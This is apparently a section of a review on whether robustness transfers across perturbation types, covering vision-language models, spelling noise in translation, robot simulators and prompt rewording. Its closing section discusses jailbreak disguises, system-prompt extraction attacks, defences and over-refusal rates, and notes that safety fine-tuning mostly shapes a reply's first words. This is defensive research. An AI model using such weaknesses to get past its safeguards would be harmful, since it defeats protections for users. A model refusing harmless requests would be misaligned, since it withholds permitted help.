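A model can answer some questions from the wording alone, so its drop in accuracy can understate how much visual information it has lost. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran the tests without pictures. On MMBench, having the picture raised accuracy by 46.7 points on average. Mild glass blur removed about 17% of that gain, and the strongest enlargement removed 66%. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the picture added only 11.9 points, so a model could lose much of its ability to use the picture without a large drop in score.

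Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Neither change is always a perturbation, because it can alter the correct answer to a question about what is above the table or what colour something is. The drops therefore include both real failures and questions whose official answer no longer fits the picture.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the settings. InternVL3.5 did so in 9.8% of the settings with 4 billion parameters and 9.0% with 14 billion. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the weaknesses come from how these models cut a picture into small patches, since shuffling or warping pixels disturbs each patch while darkening mostly preserves its structure. The training data may also be responsible,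 because dark and compressed photographs are common on the web and elastically warped ones are not. Comparing finished models can't separate the two explanations, but enlarged pictures are also common on the web, which counts against the data being the only cause.

### Consistency across close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or visual layout but need the same skill. The variants are not strictly perturbations, because their correct answers can differ from the original's, but they are close, because they test whether a model that can do a task can still do it after its surface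 changes.

Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score for a family is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct, multiplied over the four questions:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$. A model that gets all 24 answers right scores 1. With a single mistake, one of the four factors falls to 5/15, so the family's score drops to a third.

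| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct every time across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Part of the gap arises because a model has more chances to err in sixteen answers than in one. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost family score to questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, even though the input hadn't changed. The rest comes from questions that a model failed every time.

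The pattern within families is more informative about transfer. Among the top 12 models, most families with any mistake had mistakes on just one of the four questions, whereas a model that lacked a skill should fail all four versions together. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions were unrelated. Success on three versions of a task was therefore only weak evidence of success on the fourth.

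Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. It had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three versions had 11 in total. Human reviewers had checked that all four used the same logic. As with glass blur, a change that looks small to people can be large for a model, and here it was large for models from three different companies.

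Everyday questions would produce fewer failures than these, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it. However, 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions. Individual human raters, who saw only the originals, answered 90.8% of them correctly.

Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the question's author had changed an important detail, but the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise. This error is a version of the excessive invariance found in image classifiers.

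## Experiments with text, robots and language models

Most of the evidence so far is from images, where transfer depends mainly on how closely the test perturbation resembles the training ones. Perturbations in text and robotics are very different, such as a misspelled word or a slippery object, so experiments in these areas can test whether the pattern holds beyond images.

### Spelling errors in machine translation

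Belinkov and Bisk (2017) ran the closest equivalent of the image hold-out experiments in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Their network read each word letter by letter and translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They altered the source text in four artificial ways. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word, so "noise" becomes "nosie". An inner shuffle reorders every letter except the first and last, and a full shuffle reorders all the letters. A keyboard error replaces one letter with that of a neighbouring key, as in "noide".

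They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and substituted one wherever a word had a known misspelling. This changed about 40% of the words in the French test. The table gives results for French in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Trained on | Clean | Swap | Inner shuffle | Full shuffle | Keyboard | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
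| Clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Full shuffle | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Full shuffle and keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Full shuffle, keyboard and real errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

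Training on full shuffles protected the network against swaps and inner shuffles, which are milder shuffles, but lowered its score on keyboard errors from 8.3 to 3.1. Training on one broad kind of noise did not help with the others, though one network could learn all three with slightly lower scores on each.

After training on full shuffles, the network's filters gave nearly equal weight to every letter position, which suggests that it coped with shuffling by averaging the letters and ignoring their order. Belinkov and Bisk also built a network that averages letters by design. Without any noise in training, it scored 34.3 on shuffled French but only 4.3 on keyboard errors. Averaging letters thus protects against any shuffle but not against a changed letter, much as averaging pixels removes independent noise but not fog.

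Training on artificial noise hardly helped with real errors. Combining full shuffles with keyboard errors in training raised the score by 1.3 points in French and 1.6 in German, but lowered it by 1.5 in Czech. When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German errors, they found that 34% were phonetic (such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32% were missing letters. None of the four artificial noises imitates either kind. Training on real errors worked far better, but the training and test errors came from the same list, so some of the test misspellings had already appeared in training.

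*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) had more success on the same translation benchmark. It put artificial noise only in the training text and real misspellings only in the test text, and found a significant improvement when the test contained many misspellings. Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results, as could the choice of artificial noise. The 2019 experiment used a transformer, a newer type of network. Belinkov and Bisk had also replaced all the training text with noisy text, and leaving out clean examples had reduced transfer in some image experiments.

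The pretraining text of large language models contains many misspellings. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient to misspellings as humans are. But in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), real typing errors from Wikipedia lowered the performance of every model tested across six languages. Those models included BLOOM and Falcon, which are much older than today's best.

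### Simulators with random settings

Robots learn slowly and break easily, so developers often train them in a simulator. No simulator matches reality exactly, so a controller that works in simulation may fail on the real robot. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying the simulator's appearance and physics so widely that reality is effectively one more variation. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed completely randomising the parts of the simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest.

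Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from one camera picture. All its training pictures came from a simulator, which randomized the lights, camera positions and textures and added up to ten other objects to the table. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. On real pictures, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm.

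They then left out one kind of variation at a time. The table gives the average error on real pictures, in centimetres.

| Left out of training | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Random noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera positions | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Removing other objects from the training set quadrupled the error when such objects appeared in the test, but barely changed it when the target object was alone. Varying the textures and lighting did not make up for their absence. However, the other objects could differ between training and testing. A robot whose network was trained with geometric shapes around a tin of meat picked up the tin in nine of ten trials with other food items around it.

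The training set contained no real textures either, so the network's success on real tables is a form of transfer. This transfer depended on the variety of the training textures, and accuracy became much worse with fewer than 1,000 random ones.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult when a simulator has dozens of adjustable properties. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice at OpenAI. They trained a policy, the network that controls the movements, to turn a Rubik's cube in a five-fingered robot hand. (Ordinary software worked out which turns would solve the puzzle.) Training proceeded as follows:

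1. Every property, such as friction or gravity, starts at a single value based on measurements of the real robot. Its range has zero width.
2. The program picks one property at random and sets it to the lower or upper end of its current range. It draws the other properties at random from their own ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task under these conditions, and the program records the number of successful moves.
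4. After 240 attempts at one end of one range, the program averages the results. If the average is 20 moves or more, it shifts that end outwards by a fixed step of 0.02. If the average is 10 or fewer, it shifts the end inwards by the same step.
5. About half of the attempts skip this test and draw every property at random, which provides ordinary training data.

The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy can cope. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 cm. Akkaya and colleagues summarise the breadth of training by

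$$H=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable settings, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of range $i$. The quantity $e^H$ is the geometric mean of the widths, in the program's own units.

Each policy had ten trials on the real hand, and each trial ended after at most 50 moves. A full scramble takes 43 moves and is as hard as solving the cube. For every row of the table except the last, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces.

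| Training | Mean width | Average moves | Full scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | at most 0.57 | 1.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, two weeks | 0.92 | 3.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, months | 1.60 | 17.8 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic, months, best policy | 1.61 | 26.8 | 2 of 10 |
| Best policy, cameras only | 1.61 | 12.8 | 0 of 10 |

The policies with the widest ranges also trained for longer and on more computers, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the wider ranges. A simpler task, turning a solid block, allows a fairer comparison. After equal training, the policy with hand-set ranges achieved 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real robot, while the policy with automatic ranges achieved 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real robot.

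Akkaya and colleagues trained a separate network to locate the cube in camera pictures. Without randomisation, its orientation error was 4.0 degrees on simulated pictures and 128.8 degrees on real ones. Manual randomisation raised the simulated error to 6.5 degrees and cut the real error to 7.8 degrees. The rise in simulated error resembles the loss of clean accuracy in image classifiers, but it was much smaller than the improvement on real pictures.

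### A glove, tied fingers and a blanket

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the real hand in ways absent from training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The best policy still completed several turns under each condition. They did not measure success rates, so a large drop in performance could have gone unreported.

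Some of these disturbances resembled variations the policy had already met in simulation. A glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, and the simulator had varied both. The simulator had also applied random forces to the cube, which would include something like a poke. These forces came from small networks with random parameters, added to imitate unmodelled physical effects. Random networks produced better transfer between simulators than adversaries trained to cause failures, probably because the random networks were more varied.

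Tied fingers are harder to explain this way, because the simulator varied how far each joint could move, but no listed setting forces two fingers to move together. No listed setting covers the cube as a blanket does, either. These two cases are better evidence that robustness transfers to a different type of perturbation, although the lack of numbers weakens that evidence.

The policy could also adapt during a trial, because it had a memory that carried information from one moment to the next. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials. The first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. Erasing the memory partway through made the next turn slower again. A small separate network could predict the cube's size from the policy's memory, with 68% accuracy for the policy trained with the narrowest ranges and 83% for one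 trained with much wider ranges.

When the researchers disabled a random joint mid-trial, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, though it never fully recovered. Part of the fall could be a selection effect, since trials with the most damaging breakages end early and drop out of the later averages. The timing results include only trials that reached 50 turns, so they avoid this problem and are good evidence that the policy adapted to its conditions. However, the researchers did not test a policy without memory on the glove or the tied fingers. An image classifier that sees only one foggy photograph cannot adapt in this way.

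### Prompts in other words

For language models, the most common unspecified perturbation is a reworded question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models did worse on reworded benchmark questions than on the originals.

Training on several wordings helps only partly. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, each with several prompt templates. They tested the models on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, which had their own templates. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the expected answer from 0 to 1.

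Training on many templates instead of one per dataset raised the smallest Llama model's score on the worst test template from 0.210 to 0.363, and the smallest Qwen model's from 0.308 to 0.449. These are large gains on unfamiliar wordings, but the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance. Several of the methods lowered the larger Llama model's worst score.

The most reliable method used only one template in each training batch. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had proposed a similar scheme and reported strong robustness to unseen prompts. Mixing all the templates for an example in one batch worked less well, apparently because the templates pushed 57–64% of the parameters in conflicting directions.

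Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested a penalty for giving different answers to different wordings, much like the consistency penalty in AugMix. On the tasks used in training, it made the two Llama models more consistent than any other method did, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. In image experiments, the AugMix penalty had improved accuracy on corruptions not used in training. The image and language results aren't quite comparable, because the image classifiers kept the same categories while the language models faced new tasks and new templates at once.

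*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) attributes 54% of the variation in scores on individual examples to the combination of wording and example. A template that works on one question may fail on the next, so replacing the worst templates would leave much of the inconsistency in place.

Results are more encouraging when the task stays the same. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained models on 5 or 10 prompt formats and tested them on 5 others for the same dataset. Training on more formats generally improved both accuracy and agreement on the new ones, although going from 5 to 10 caused a small drop on one of the four datasets. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) changed the form of the answer, such as multiple choice or fill-in-the-blank. It found that models were more consistent after varied training, but a clear gap remained,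 even in larger models.

Training on a single prompt template can be enough to make a model robust to others when it mainly needs to learn the task. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a stated distribution, always with the same prompt. It then tested them with the prompt rephrased as a question, with its settings in a data format, or with an irrelevant sentence added. Each fine-tuned model did better on its worst version of the prompt than the original model did on its best. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) fine-tuned small models to judge film reviews with one prompt style, and their accuracy stayed high on two others.

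*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that language models often kept high accuracy on standard instructions even when every training instruction had been altered. Models with about 70 billion parameters benefited substantially, but those with 7 or 8 billion benefited inconsistently. Image classifiers trained only on noisy pictures usually lost accuracy on clean ones. Pretraining on ordinary text may protect the large language models from this loss.

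### Safety training and held-out attacks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers disguise the requests to get around this. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a successful disguise as a failure of invariance, because the model's response changes even though the intent is still harmful. In the terms used for images, the disguise is an adversarial perturbation and refusal is the correct answer.

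A model could resist every disguise by refusing everything, so a useful test must measure refusals of harmless requests as well as resistance to disguised harmful ones. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports both for a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, components that control how a model combines information from different parts of a text. The researchers trained the defence on three families of harmful requests: plain requests, requests in disguises written by people, and requests with added text found by computer search. They then trained a separate version on each family alone.

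| Harmful examples in training | Average attack rejection | Harmless requests passed | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written disguises only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Computer-generated text only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |

Training on a single family barely lowered the rejection rate and raised over-refusal by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The most striking result is for the version trained on plain requests, whose harmful examples contained no disguises. However, the average may include the family used in training, so it may not be a pure held-out score. The last two columns presumably come from different sets of harmless requests, with more suspicious-looking ones in the over-refusal test. On that test, every version wrongly refused about one request in ten.

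Detecting attacks worked even better on held-out families. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions, leaving out one of four attack families at a time. It caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. Each test had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

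High scores on fixed collections of attacks can be misleading, as they were for image classifiers. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared fixed prompts with attackers that adapt to the defence. On one model, which of two defences was stronger depended on the test. Testing on held-out attack families doesn't solve this problem if those attacks weren't designed to defeat the new defence.

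*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) discusses evidence that ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first words of a reply, so an attack that gets past those words can still succeed. The paper's method trains the model to adopt a safe role throughout the reply. In most models, this led to fewer outright refusals of harmless requests than ordinary fine-tuning did, so more robust safety training doesn't necessarily make a model refuse more often.

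### Novelty outside images

The four grades of novelty also apply to text, and much of the research still tests the easiest one, which is fresh samples of the kind of perturbation used in training. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned six models on one type of alteration at a time, such as random typing errors, and tested each on the matching type. *On-Policy Consistency Training* likewise tested on new harmful requests with the same kind of disguise as in training.

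*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) includes a test on attacks stronger than those used in training. Models of all sizes trained against attacks with up to 64 rounds of computer search also became more robust to attacks with 128 rounds. In another test, the training attack added random text and the test attack added text chosen by search, so the two were similar in type at best. Small models gained more than large ones in this test. The paper suggests that small models use simpler cues to recognise an attack, so merely seeing strange text at the end of a request helps them.

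The results differ most from those on images when the test perturbation is unlike those used in training. Translation networks trained from scratch showed the same pattern as image models, with good transfer between kinds of shuffling and none from shuffling to keyboard errors. Pretrained language models often transferred well from one prompt style or attack family to another, but pretraining makes it hard to say what is new to them. A prompt format or published attack left out of fine-tuning may have appeared thousands of times in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning may then teach the model when to use an ability it already had, and a test on a held-out family can't distinguish this from robustness to perturbations absent from all its training.
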